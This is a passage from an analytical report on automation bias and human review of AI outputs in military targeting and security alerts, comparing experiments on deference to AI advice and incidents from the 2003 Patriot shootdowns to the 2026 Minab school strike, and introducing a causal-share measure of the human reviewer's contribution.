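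The results of the aircraft and drone studies look closer when reversals are calculated as a share of the same total. Holbrook and colleagues counted reversals as a share of disagreements, while Kahn and colleagues counted them as a share of all rounds with AI advice. Wrong advice contradicts a person only when their first answer was right. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, the AI contradicted a right answer in about 199 of the cadets' rounds and 414 of the public's.

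| Group | Gave way when the AI disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cadets (wrong advice only) | about 10% |
| Young, university-educated public (wrong advice only) | about 35% |
| Students in the drone task (all disagreements) | 58% |
| Online adults in the drone task (all disagreements) | 67% |

The cadets' figure depends on their assumed accuracy, but it would reach only about 16% if their first answers had been guesses. The drone figures include disagreements in which the robot happened to be right, so they are not exactly comparable with the cadets' figure. A large difference remains after the conversion.

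The Israeli study compared an AI with human intelligence officers, whereas Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser for comparison, so the two results are not on the same scale. Soldiers could approve fewer strikes based on AI intelligence than on human intelligence and still follow too many wrong AI labels. The same people could therefore show "aversion" in one study and "overtrust" in another.

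### Possible explanations for the differences

Task difficulty does not explain why people gave way to the AI more often in the drone task than in the aircraft task. People in the drone task were right 65% to 72% of the time before any advice, while members of the public in the aircraft task were right only about 52% of the time in untimed practice. Within each experiment, however, people who felt unsure or had done badly in practice were more likely to change their answers, so how hard the task feels to the person deciding probably matters more than the average score.

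People's ability to check the answer fits the overall pattern better. Deference was highest in the drone task, where participants had only their memory of a briefly shown picture, and lowest among cadets, who could compare the aircraft with a guide. Members of the public had the same guide but deferred about three times as often as the cadets, which suggests that evidence helps only people who can interpret it. The Israeli result also suggests that evidence matters, since more detail changed how participants treated intelligence from the AI.

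The only comparison within a single experiment modestly supports this explanation. Hiding a feature of the aircraft raised the rate of changed answers by only about 3.5 percentage points. The harder rounds always came last, so tiredness or practice may have affected the result. Many participants also could not identify the aircraft even when every feature was visible.

Holbrook and colleagues emphasised the high stakes by showing participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, but most participants still deferred to the AI. They were less willing, though, to change a judgement from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". The Israeli personnel were most reluctant to act on AI intelligence when collateral damage would be high. Both results fit the idea that high stakes make people wary of advice to kill, which is different from distrusting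 advice because it comes from a machine. An experiment could separate these two explanations by having the AI advise against a strike that the person favours.

After adjustment, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 61% lower than the public's. Training may explain the difference, but the comparison cannot establish this because the groups also differed in nationality, sex and survey date, and only 45% of invited cadets completed the survey. AI education is a doubtful explanation, since AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the background index, almost exactly at the peak of the fitted curve from the nine-country survey. Kahn and colleagues place the cadets beyond the peak, which better fits the raw averages, since those peak near 0.2.

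Skill at recognising aircraft remains a strong candidate explanation, even though practice scores showed no effect in the regression. Skilled people are right more often at first, which gives wrong advice more chances to mislead them, but they are less likely to give way each time. These two effects can cancel out in a count of all rounds with wrong advice.

Answering before seeing the advice cannot explain the pattern by itself. Participants in the aircraft and drone tasks all did this, yet they gave way to the advice at rates ranging from about 10% to 67%. The veterinary radiologists described earlier also answered first, but they changed only about 5% of contested answers. They were professionals and still had the image in front of them. People seem more likely to keep a recorded first answer when they have the skill and evidence to support it than when they are relying on a half-remembered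 glimpse.

Skill and access to evidence are therefore the most promising explanations for a workflow designer to test first. No study varied both while keeping the task, the AI and the participants the same.

### What surveys and simulations leave out

None of these experiments lasted as long as a working shift. Cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the survey, and the drone task had 12 trials. A screener or analyst may work with the same system for months, become bored and learn how it tends to behave. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. The advice in the aircraft and drone tasks was right only about half the time, so short experiments like these may understate how readily people follow a system that has rarely been wrong.

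The drone task also used an unusual mix of cases. Half of the photographs in each series carried an enemy symbol, so the effects of rare threats and frequent false alarms described earlier could not develop. No one measured errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues could not test for them in the aircraft task because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

Wrong answers in these experiments did not cause deaths or lead to inquiries. Cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of a course, and the online participants in the drone task received $4.50. Holbrook and colleagues report that people took the task seriously, but that it was not particularly stressful and did not resemble real military procedures. Real consequences could make people check more carefully, or follow the system because an error seems easier to defend when the software made it too.

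The experiments also leave out command pressure. Commanders could push approvals up by demanding more targets, or down because they fear civilian deaths. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures might require personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. Tests of individuals would not reveal the resulting errors, because they would come from the organisation. The researchers suggest studying this through laboratory experiments with teams.

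The number of cases can matter more than the approval rate. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 80% of the human-sourced targets and only 10% of the AI's, they would approve 80 human-sourced strikes and 1,825 AI-sourced ones. An experiment that gives every participant the same few cases can detect greater caution towards the AI, but it cannot show how many more strikes officers would approve.

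## Incidents in which the human check failed

Six real incidents each involved at least one factor missing from the experiments: deaths, pressure from commanders, or a system that people had relied on for years. They show where a human check can fail, but they cannot show how often, because investigators and journalists look mainly into cases that go wrong, and hindsight makes clues look more obvious than they were at the time.

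The evidence for these incidents is uneven. Official inquiries established the main facts of the two air-defence cases. The accounts from Syria and Gaza are based largely on journalism, and the armed forces involved reject important parts of them. The Pentagon has not released its findings on the school strike in Minab.

### Patriot crews and two friendly aircraft, 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait with a crew of two. The second, ten days later, was a US Navy F/A-18 with one pilot. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

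According to the British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss, the Patriot crew's screen showed an incoming missile. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack, and fired, which the rules of engagement allowed.

The battery crew lacked much of the information that could have contradicted the software's label. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably failed without warning its crew. Because its communications equipment was still in transit, the battery had no direct link to the wider picture of friendly flights. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered types found around the world and not just those Iraq was likely to have. The board thought that if the battery crew had waited, the software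 would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in a period with about 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly 4,600 friendly flights for each missile. If one friendly aircraft in 50 fails to answer an IFF query and a missile never answers, silence is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. Silence would then raise the odds of a missile from 1 to 4,600 to about 1 to 92. A missile label would have to be 92 times as likely for a missile as for a friendly aircraft to make the chances even. This estimate is rough, since most sorties never passed near a Patriot battery, but a missile label and a missing reply were weaker evidence than they must have seemed.

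In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues trace the errors to how the Army ran the system. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default. In that mode, Patriot fires at targets that meet set criteria unless someone stops it. Critics said the training relied on rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. Patriot had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War, which encouraged operators to trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, where a person had to approve engagements, and the crew approved firing on a wrongly identified track.

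Kahn and colleagues describe the Tornado incident as automation bias. It fits the broad definition, but it is a doubtful example under the narrower one, which requires contrary evidence, because the operators had almost none in view. More sceptical operators might have waited a little longer, but a working link to other units would have given them information to check the system's classification against.

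The Defense Science Board found that identification friend or foe (IFF) systems had performed very poorly, and noted that training exercises had exposed the problem before the war. Kahn and colleagues report that the board blamed a series of human and technical failures, including displays and software that did not suit the mission. In a third friendly-fire incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system.

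### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system with much the same functions as Patriot. Both can identify tracks automatically, recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire without human input. But the Navy preferred human decisions, and several qualified sailors took part in identifying each radar track. Kahn and colleagues quote Navy training material that warned of faults in the identification equipment.

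Later summaries disagree about what Aegis reported. According to Kahn and colleagues, it identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, and the crew failed to take this in. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of that account. Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's position, its steady climb, and a transponder code of a kind that both civilian and military aircraft use. It did not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to work out from the data that this was an airliner.

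The crew went wrong early, when an operator reported a second transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The ship's recordings contain no such code from the airliner. According to the inquiry, the operator's equipment was probably still querying the area around Bandar Abbas airport, which the airliner had left and which military aircraft also used. After hearing "F-14", crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the recorded data showed it climbing. The inquiry called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they expected.

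The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the *Stark*, the year before. The airliner did not answer radio warnings, and its whole flight lasted about seven minutes.

The display made the altitude error more likely. The large screens in the combat centre did not show altitude, so operators had to read it as a number on a smaller display and compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US officer, recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

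Several sailors examined the track, but their judgements were not independent. After one person said "F-14" over the ship's internal network, each repetition sounded like confirmation although it came from the same mistaken reading. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. Someone on the *Vincennes* also called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the ship's captain acknowledged the remark.

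It is not clear that the Navy learned the lesson about missing replies. A Navy training manual from 1991, which Kahn and colleagues quote, told crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that gave no correct IFF response, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short. That default may be defensible for a ship under missile attack, but near a busy air route it leads crews to treat a broken or missing transponder as evidence of hostility.

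### A vehicle near Barisha, 2019

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Three men were driving through the village, about 300 metres from the compound. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that US personnel missed their vehicle because most surveillance was focused on the compound, but Project Maven software then detected it. The ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two of the men, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

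Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. But a program that detects every vehicle raises the same alarm for farm labourers as for fighters, so its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence for or against hostility. The vehicle's path, speed or response to a warning might have changed the odds that it was hostile.

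The published account does not establish what the commander knew beyond the detection, or whether the software's role affected the decision. A person who had spotted the vehicle unaided might have ordered the same attack. The software drew the commander's attention to a vehicle that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, during a raid, when any new arrival could look like reinforcements. In that setting, a detection can make a vehicle seem hostile even when the display does not label it as a threat.

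Better detection would not have closed the gap, because an analyst who recognised every vehicle would still not know who was inside. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures may not describe the 2019 version of Maven, and they certainly do not describe today's.

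Maven had already been used in war for about two years. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi uses Manson's reporting to date its introduction in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. Developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. The official in charge of integrating the software described conditions there as "more of a free-for-all" than in better-known wars.

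Shabibi's analysis of Somalia finds that civilian harm rose after Maven arrived and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. This weakens confident claims that AI has made targeting more precise, but it does not show that Maven caused the rise, since the number of strikes and the rules for approving them may also have changed over the same period. Comparing strikes that used the software with similar ones that did not would help, but outsiders cannot do this because the US military keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted.

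### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system used in the Gaza war, is about how much checking people did before they approved an attack. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored Palestinians in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

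According to these officers, the military approved wide use of the list after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that about 90% were right. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male, and adding only a "stamp of approval".

If these figures are accurate, reviewers had very little time for judgement. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If one name in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. Confirming that a target is male would remove women the system had marked by mistake, but it would not distinguish civilian men from militants.

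Even the 90% figure depends on what reviewers counted as a correct identification. One source told Abraham that the system's training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom the source did not regard as militants. If reviewers used the same loose definition of a militant when they checked the sample, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

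The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definition of a target and the military's own rules.

Later reporting conflicts with that denial. In December 2024, Elizabeth Dwoskin reported in the Washington Post that Lavender did produce predictions about who was a militant. Two people familiar with the practice told her that the military had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration. The military replied that its tools had made a human-led process more accurate and that an officer had to sign off on recommendations.

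The two sides may be describing different things, since a written rule can require an independent examination while a unit under pressure gives each name 20 seconds. The accounts of brief approvals come from a small number of mostly anonymous people, so they cannot establish how common the practice was. The military's description of its rules is not evidence of what reviewers did. Logs of the time spent on each name, the sources opened and the share of names rejected would resolve much of the disagreement.

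### A stored label at Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and there has been no final count.

According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary military investigation found that US forces were striking an Iranian base that had once included the school building. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list.

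The building's change of use was visible in satellite images. Images from 2013 showed the school and the base in one compound, and images from 2016 showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The school also had a website.

The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least one analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but that the systems holding the information did not communicate with one another and the note went unseen. According to a source cited by The New Arab, a separate surveillance tool also picked up the changes, but its findings never reached the targeting database.

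Senator Kaine, who sits on the US Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to the defence secretary in July that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst raised concerns (Kaine, 2026). Reviews that consulted the same faulty database would have added no evidence, just as the analyst's check against a copied blocklist added none. They could still have made the entry look better supported, because each would have given the record a recent date and another approval.

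CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed alerts in critical databases warning that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two of its sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The platform on which staff developed targets displayed the alerts but let commanders proceed.

One possible excuse is that a commander learns little about any one entry from a warning attached to a great many. The number of targets that carried the alert is not public. But a large set of old entries is still risky. If 1% of military buildings changed use each year, nearly 10% of ten-year-old entries would be wrong, or about 96 in a list of 1,000. At an hour per entry, rechecking all 1,000 would take 125 analysts one eight-hour day. That is a lot of work on the eve of a war, though staff could have started with the oldest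 entries and those next to civilian buildings.

Most of the staff who might have pressed for such checks were gone. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon had dissolved its programme for reducing civilian harm, and that one of its senior advisers, a former targeting specialist named Bryant, lost his job in the spring 2025 cuts.

It is still unclear whether AI contributed. People suspected it immediately because the US military was using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, on a large scale. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and suggested which unit should strike a target and with what weapons. The Decoder reports that the system included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and suggested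 roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

People with knowledge of the strike soon blamed humans rather than AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March that the early speculation about AI had been wrong. Lawfare argued that a deeply flawed process for selecting targets was at fault, whether or not it included AI. Kaine's letter also refers to lists of targets selected before the war, which fits an old entry on a list better than a recent misreading of an image.

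Later reports again described AI as a contributing factor. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials described a "cascade of preventable failures", including gaps in the data, cuts to civilian-protection staff and over-reliance on AI. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that several outlets had reported the same combination of old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

These accounts are compatible. Software can pass on a wrong entry without having created it, and staff may check less when a system delivers a finished target with coordinates and a recommended weapon. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. But no published evidence shows that Maven or Claude labelled the school as military,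 or scored it at all. From what is known, the strike was a failure of the human check on a stored label, and the evidence does not show an AI error.

The missile seems to have hit the point it was aimed at. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base next door. The White House and State Department rejected the mission's report. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which is a separate legal question from how the error arose.

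Kaine asked the Pentagon to explain by 14 August how analysts can report doubts about a target and what happens after they do. Any organisation that keeps a list of threats should ask the same questions. An analyst's doubt needs to change the entry's status so that the next person to open the entry cannot approve it without addressing the doubt.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County, 2025

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice when gun-detection software from the company Omnilert, running on a security camera, flagged the crisp packet in his hands as a possible gun. About 20 minutes after he finished eating, by his account, police arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel and handcuffed him. They searched him and found no weapon.

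At least two sets of people reviewed the image before that. Omnilert said its review team verified what looked like a firearm and passed the alert to the school district's safety staff within seconds. According to the principal's letter to families, the district's security department then confirmed there was no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise it had been cancelled and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support.

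The software and the first reviewers were wrong. The second reviewers were right, but their decision had no effect. The alert also became more definite as people passed it on. It began as a possible gun in a camera image, but police later said that officers had responded to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The officers could not have known from that wording that the report had started with software or that anyone had doubted it.

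Omnilert said that the system had operated as designed, and the district's superintendent said that it had done its job by alerting people who could take a look. Those statements are fair about the software if the district had accepted some false alarms in order to catch real guns, but not about the workflow as a whole, which was meant to keep false alarms from reaching armed officers.

Raising the alarm threshold would reduce such cases but could also cause the software to miss real guns. In January 2025, Omnilert's software failed to detect the gun a student used in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, because he was too far from a camera. The failure at Kenwood could be addressed without raising the threshold. Everyone who receives an alert should also receive its cancellation, and anyone about to call the police should first have to open the alert's current status. If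 officers are already on their way, the person who cancels the alert needs a direct line to the dispatcher.

### The failed steps side by side

Some of the signs in the table were visible only to people who had no part in the decision, such as the captain of the *Sides* or the analyst who wrote the note on Minab, while others were available to the person deciding. An auditor can look for the same signs in a workflow that has not yet had an accident, and should also count how often they appear when nothing goes wrong.

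| Incident | What the system or record supplied | Step that failed | Sign visible beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | A wrong label: "missile" | Checking the label against an independent source | IFF had performed poorly in training exercises |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Correct altitude data, but no identification of the aircraft | Reading and reporting the data | The *Sides* judged the aircraft harmless, and someone on the *Vincennes* suggested a commercial flight |
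| Barisha, 2019 | Reportedly a correct detection of a vehicle | Moving from "vehicle" to "threat"; the evidence for that step is not public | The detection held no information about who was inside |
| Lavender, 2023–24 | Reportedly a list of suspected militants | Examining each name, according to intelligence officers; the Israeli military denies this | A sample check had reportedly found about one name in ten to be wrong |
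| Minab, 2026 | An outdated record of a military building | Verifying the record again before approving the strike | Warnings about old data, and an analyst's note from 2019 |
| Baltimore County, 2025 | A wrong label: "gun" | Passing on the reviewers' cancellation | The alert already stood as cancelled in the system |

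## How much of the decision is the person's own

If an officer approves nearly every name on a list, the list determines almost all of the results. Douer and Meyer devised a measure of the person's contribution in such cases, called the causal share, which is the part of the variation in outcomes that comes from the person and not from the AI. It runs from 0, when the AI's output fully determines the outcome, to 1, when the outcome is unrelated to the AI's output.

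### Calculating the causal share

The calculation uses entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The general formula is:

entropy = −sum over outcomes of (probability × log₂ of that probability)

The causal share compares how uncertain the decision remains once someone knows the AI's output with how uncertain it was to begin with:

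causal share = entropy of the decision once the AI's output is known ÷ total entropy of the decision

Suppose an AI labels half of all cases "threat" and half "not a threat", and a decider follows both labels 95% of the time. The decider then calls half of the cases threats, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Anyone who knows the label can predict the decision with 95% confidence, which leaves this much uncertainty:

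−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

The causal share is therefore about 0.29 for a person who overrules 5% of the AI's labels. The same calculation gives 0.88 for a person who overrules 30%, so in both cases the share is higher than the overrule rate.

The result also depends on which cases an auditor counts. In the alarm-only review described earlier, the AI flags 585 of 10,000 bags and the decider confirms about 21% of those alarms. The total entropy is about 0.095 bits per bag, of which 0.043 bits remain once the label is known, so the decider's share is about 0.46. If the auditor counts only the flagged bags, the share is 1, however carelessly the decider works, because every bag has the same "threat" label, which therefore cannot explain why some pass and others do not.

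### Influence without care or skill

The main objection to the measure is that a person can score highly by deciding badly. Someone who ignores the AI and tosses a coin has a causal share of 1, while a careful person who agrees with an excellent AI scores close to 0.

The table shows how much the score can differ from the quality of the work. In this hypothetical example, an AI labels 1,000 cases, half of them threats, and mislabels five threats and five harmless cases.

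| What the decider does | Causal share | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label without looking | 0 | 10 |
| Corrects eight of the AI's errors, four of each kind, and changes nothing else | 0.07 | 2 |
| Ignores the labels, judges every case alone and is right 99% of the time | 0.14 | 10 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 500 |
| Reverses every label | 0 | 990 |

The decider who corrects eight errors does the most good but has a share of only 0.07. The decider who never uses the labels has a share of only 0.14, because this person and the AI are both accurate and agree on nearly every case, and the formula does not distinguish agreement from obedience. A decider who reverses every label has the same share as one who accepts every label, since the label perfectly predicts the decision in both cases.

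These scores are consistent with Douer and Meyer's definition, which covers the person's unique contribution to the outcomes, not the quality of that contribution. Douer and Meyer use the measure mainly to argue that keeping a human "in the loop" can mean very little in practice, and it works well for that purpose. A share near 0 over thousands of cases shows that the AI's labels almost fully predict the outcomes, but not whether the person corrected the few labels that were wrong.

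### What the model predicts

Douer and Meyer calculated the share of the decision that would belong to an ideal decider who knows how good the AI is and optimally combines its label with their own observation. This share depends mainly on how well the person and the AI can each tell threats from harmless cases, measured as d′. In their example of a weapon system, the person's share falls below 20% once the AI's d′ is more than twice the person's, and is close to 0 once it is more than three times the person's. If the two are equally good, the person's share is 40% to 60% when both are accurate and 60% to 80% when both are poor, because a poor AI gives the person little reason to change their mind.

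The person's ideal share of the decision also depends on the AI's alarm threshold. With an AI three times as sensitive as the person, that share is below 10% if both use similar thresholds. It rises to between 40% and 50% if their thresholds are very different, because the AI's recommendations then reflect priorities that differ from the person's.

The model also gives an approver and a supervisor the same share, because it leaves out time and so cannot represent momentary distraction. It assumes that the person and the AI observe unrelated features of the target and that neither the person nor the AI changes over time, so it does not cover a person who is still learning the system or is tired at the end of a shift.

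### Predicted and measured shares in the laboratory

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested these predictions on 90 students at Tel Aviv University, who played factory inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be taller than intact ones, but the heights overlapped. A red or green square showed whether an automated system had classified the item as defective. The students then accepted or rejected the item and immediately learned whether they had been right.

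Four in ten items were defective. Students earned one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. Each student worked through 100 items with each of two systems, and the instructions described the first 50 as practice.

The researchers set the students' ability by changing how much the heights overlapped. Someone with a d′ of 1 can classify about 69% of items correctly, and someone with a d′ of 2.3 about 87%. The first experiment had 60 students and varied both the person's ability and the system's. The second had 30 students, all with a d′ of 1, and compared two accurate systems, one of which had a very low alarm threshold. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, later repeated two of the conditions with 30 pairs of students. One student in each pair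 decided and the other watched.

| Experiment | Person's d′ | AI's d′ | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| First | 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| First | 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| First | 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |
| Second, similar thresholds | 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 43% |
| Second, very low AI threshold | 1 | 2.3 | 73% | 85% |
| Pairs | 1 | 1 | 69% | 81% |
| Pairs | 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 49% |

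The model correctly predicted which conditions would produce larger shares. Across the six conditions of the first two experiments, predicted and measured shares correlated at 0.98. But a correlation can be that high even when the predictions are far off, as they were when a weak decider worked with an accurate system at a similar threshold. The measured share in that case was between 43% and 49% in all three experiments, about four times the predicted 12%.

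### Intervening more than is useful

The extra influence made the results worse. In the first experiment, weak deciders using the accurate system reached a combined d′ of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better by looking only at the coloured square.

In the experiment with pairs, deciders rejected 85% of the defective items but also 62% of the intact ones when the square was red. When it was green, they rejected 30% of the defective items and 10% of the intact ones. Combined with the system's own error rates, these averages imply that deciders made about 19 wrong decisions per 100 items, missing about nine defective items and rejecting about ten intact ones. The system alone made 13, missing five defective items and rejecting eight intact ones.

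Douer and Meyer attribute this to deciders overestimating their own ability. The ratings partly support this. Weak deciders rated their own ability only a little lower than accurate ones did (4.5 out of 7, versus 5.3). But the deciders in the pairs rated the accurate system well above themselves and still overruled it too often.

Students made a different mistake with the system that had a very low threshold. It caught 99.6% of defective items but also flagged 65% of intact ones, so only about half of its red signals were right. Its green signals were right 99% of the time. The best strategy was to accept almost everything marked green and judge the red items carefully. Students came close to this strategy on the red items but kept second-guessing the green ones. Their d′ with the system was 1.0, no better than without it, although their causal share was 85%. An AI with a low threshold is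 most reliable when it raises no alarm, and a person who is equally suspicious of both labels loses that benefit.

These students deferred too little to the system even though they learned the correct answer after every item, while participants in the drone-strike experiment, who got no feedback, deferred too much. Feedback alone therefore does not guarantee that people will rely on a system the right amount. Douer and Meyer suggest continuously showing people how well both they and the system perform. The students' screen showed their own score but no running record for the system, so their experiment did not test this suggestion.

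The task was artificial, and the person could add only the rectangle's height. A screener or analyst may know something the AI does not, such as a recent change of flight schedule, which would make it worthwhile to intervene more. The results apply best to reviewers who have only a weaker version of the AI's evidence.

### How actors and observers judged responsibility

In the experiment with pairs, the observer sat behind the decider and saw every item, signal, decision and result. Both then used a seven-point scale to rate how much the decider had contributed.

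| Rating of the decider's contribution | Less accurate AI | Accurate AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciders rating themselves | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Observers rating the decider | 4.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Measured causal share | 81% | 49% | 32 points |

Observers made less allowance than deciders for the quality of the AI, so with the accurate system they held deciders more responsible than deciders held themselves. Overall, observers did not assign more responsibility than deciders did. At the end, deciders reported relying much more on the accurate system than on the less accurate one, while observers thought deciders had relied on it only slightly more.

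Deciders and the less accurate system both had a d′ of 1, but deciders rated themselves significantly better. They seem to have taken the system's errors as evidence that it was bad, while attributing their own to bad luck.

Douer and Meyer also cite their research in a factory control room, where managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the operators' causal share justified. A manager or investigator who reviews an incident usually sees less than the laboratory observers did, and knows that the outcome was bad. However, the observers answered questions about reliance and contribution, so their ratings do not show whom they would have blamed for harm.

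On average, people judged their own contribution fairly accurately. In the first two experiments, the groups with larger measured shares also felt they had contributed more. Douer and Meyer's statistical analysis suggests that this feeling depended more on how good people thought the system was than on how much they had influenced the results. A person who hears that a new AI is excellent may therefore feel less responsible before their behaviour changes.

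### Feeling responsible when few options remain

An AI can also reduce someone's influence by removing options. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. Each time, the screen showed six actions, and a simulated AI greyed out those it classed as unsafe. This left six, four, two or one, depending on the participant's group. Participants had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all.

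The correct action was available in each of the first nine emergencies. In the last one, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a bad outcome before answering questions about responsibility.

People with one available action felt less responsible than those in the other groups. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood the situation less well. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference to how responsible people felt. Only the group with one action made significantly better decisions than the others.

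People apparently need only one real alternative to feel that a decision is theirs, but the groups that felt equally responsible would have different causal shares. If each of the six actions was equally common over many emergencies, the total entropy would be 2.58 bits. Someone choosing between two actions can contribute at most 1 bit, so their share could not exceed 39%, while someone choosing among all six could reach 100%.

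A designer could exploit this by adding a second option that nobody would sensibly choose. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. In their experiment, the option to reject every action was nearly a pseudo-choice. Participants used it in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not resolve the emergency. An interface that offers an officer "approve" or "reject" has the same defect if the officer lacks the time or information to justify a rejection.

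According to the study's summary, judgements of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. The participants were novices, and nobody was hurt when the drone crashed.

### Sharing responsibility with an AI

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) examines the more common case in which an AI only warns and the person acts. In two experiments, 940 people read about a driver whose car had a warning device. For 746 of them, the device was an AI assistant, either active or inactive, and for the other 194 it did not use AI. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100.

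| Effect of an active AI assistant, compared with an inactive one | Driver's rating | AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The car crashed | 28 points lower | 47 points higher |
| The driver avoided a crash | 43 points lower | 137 points higher |

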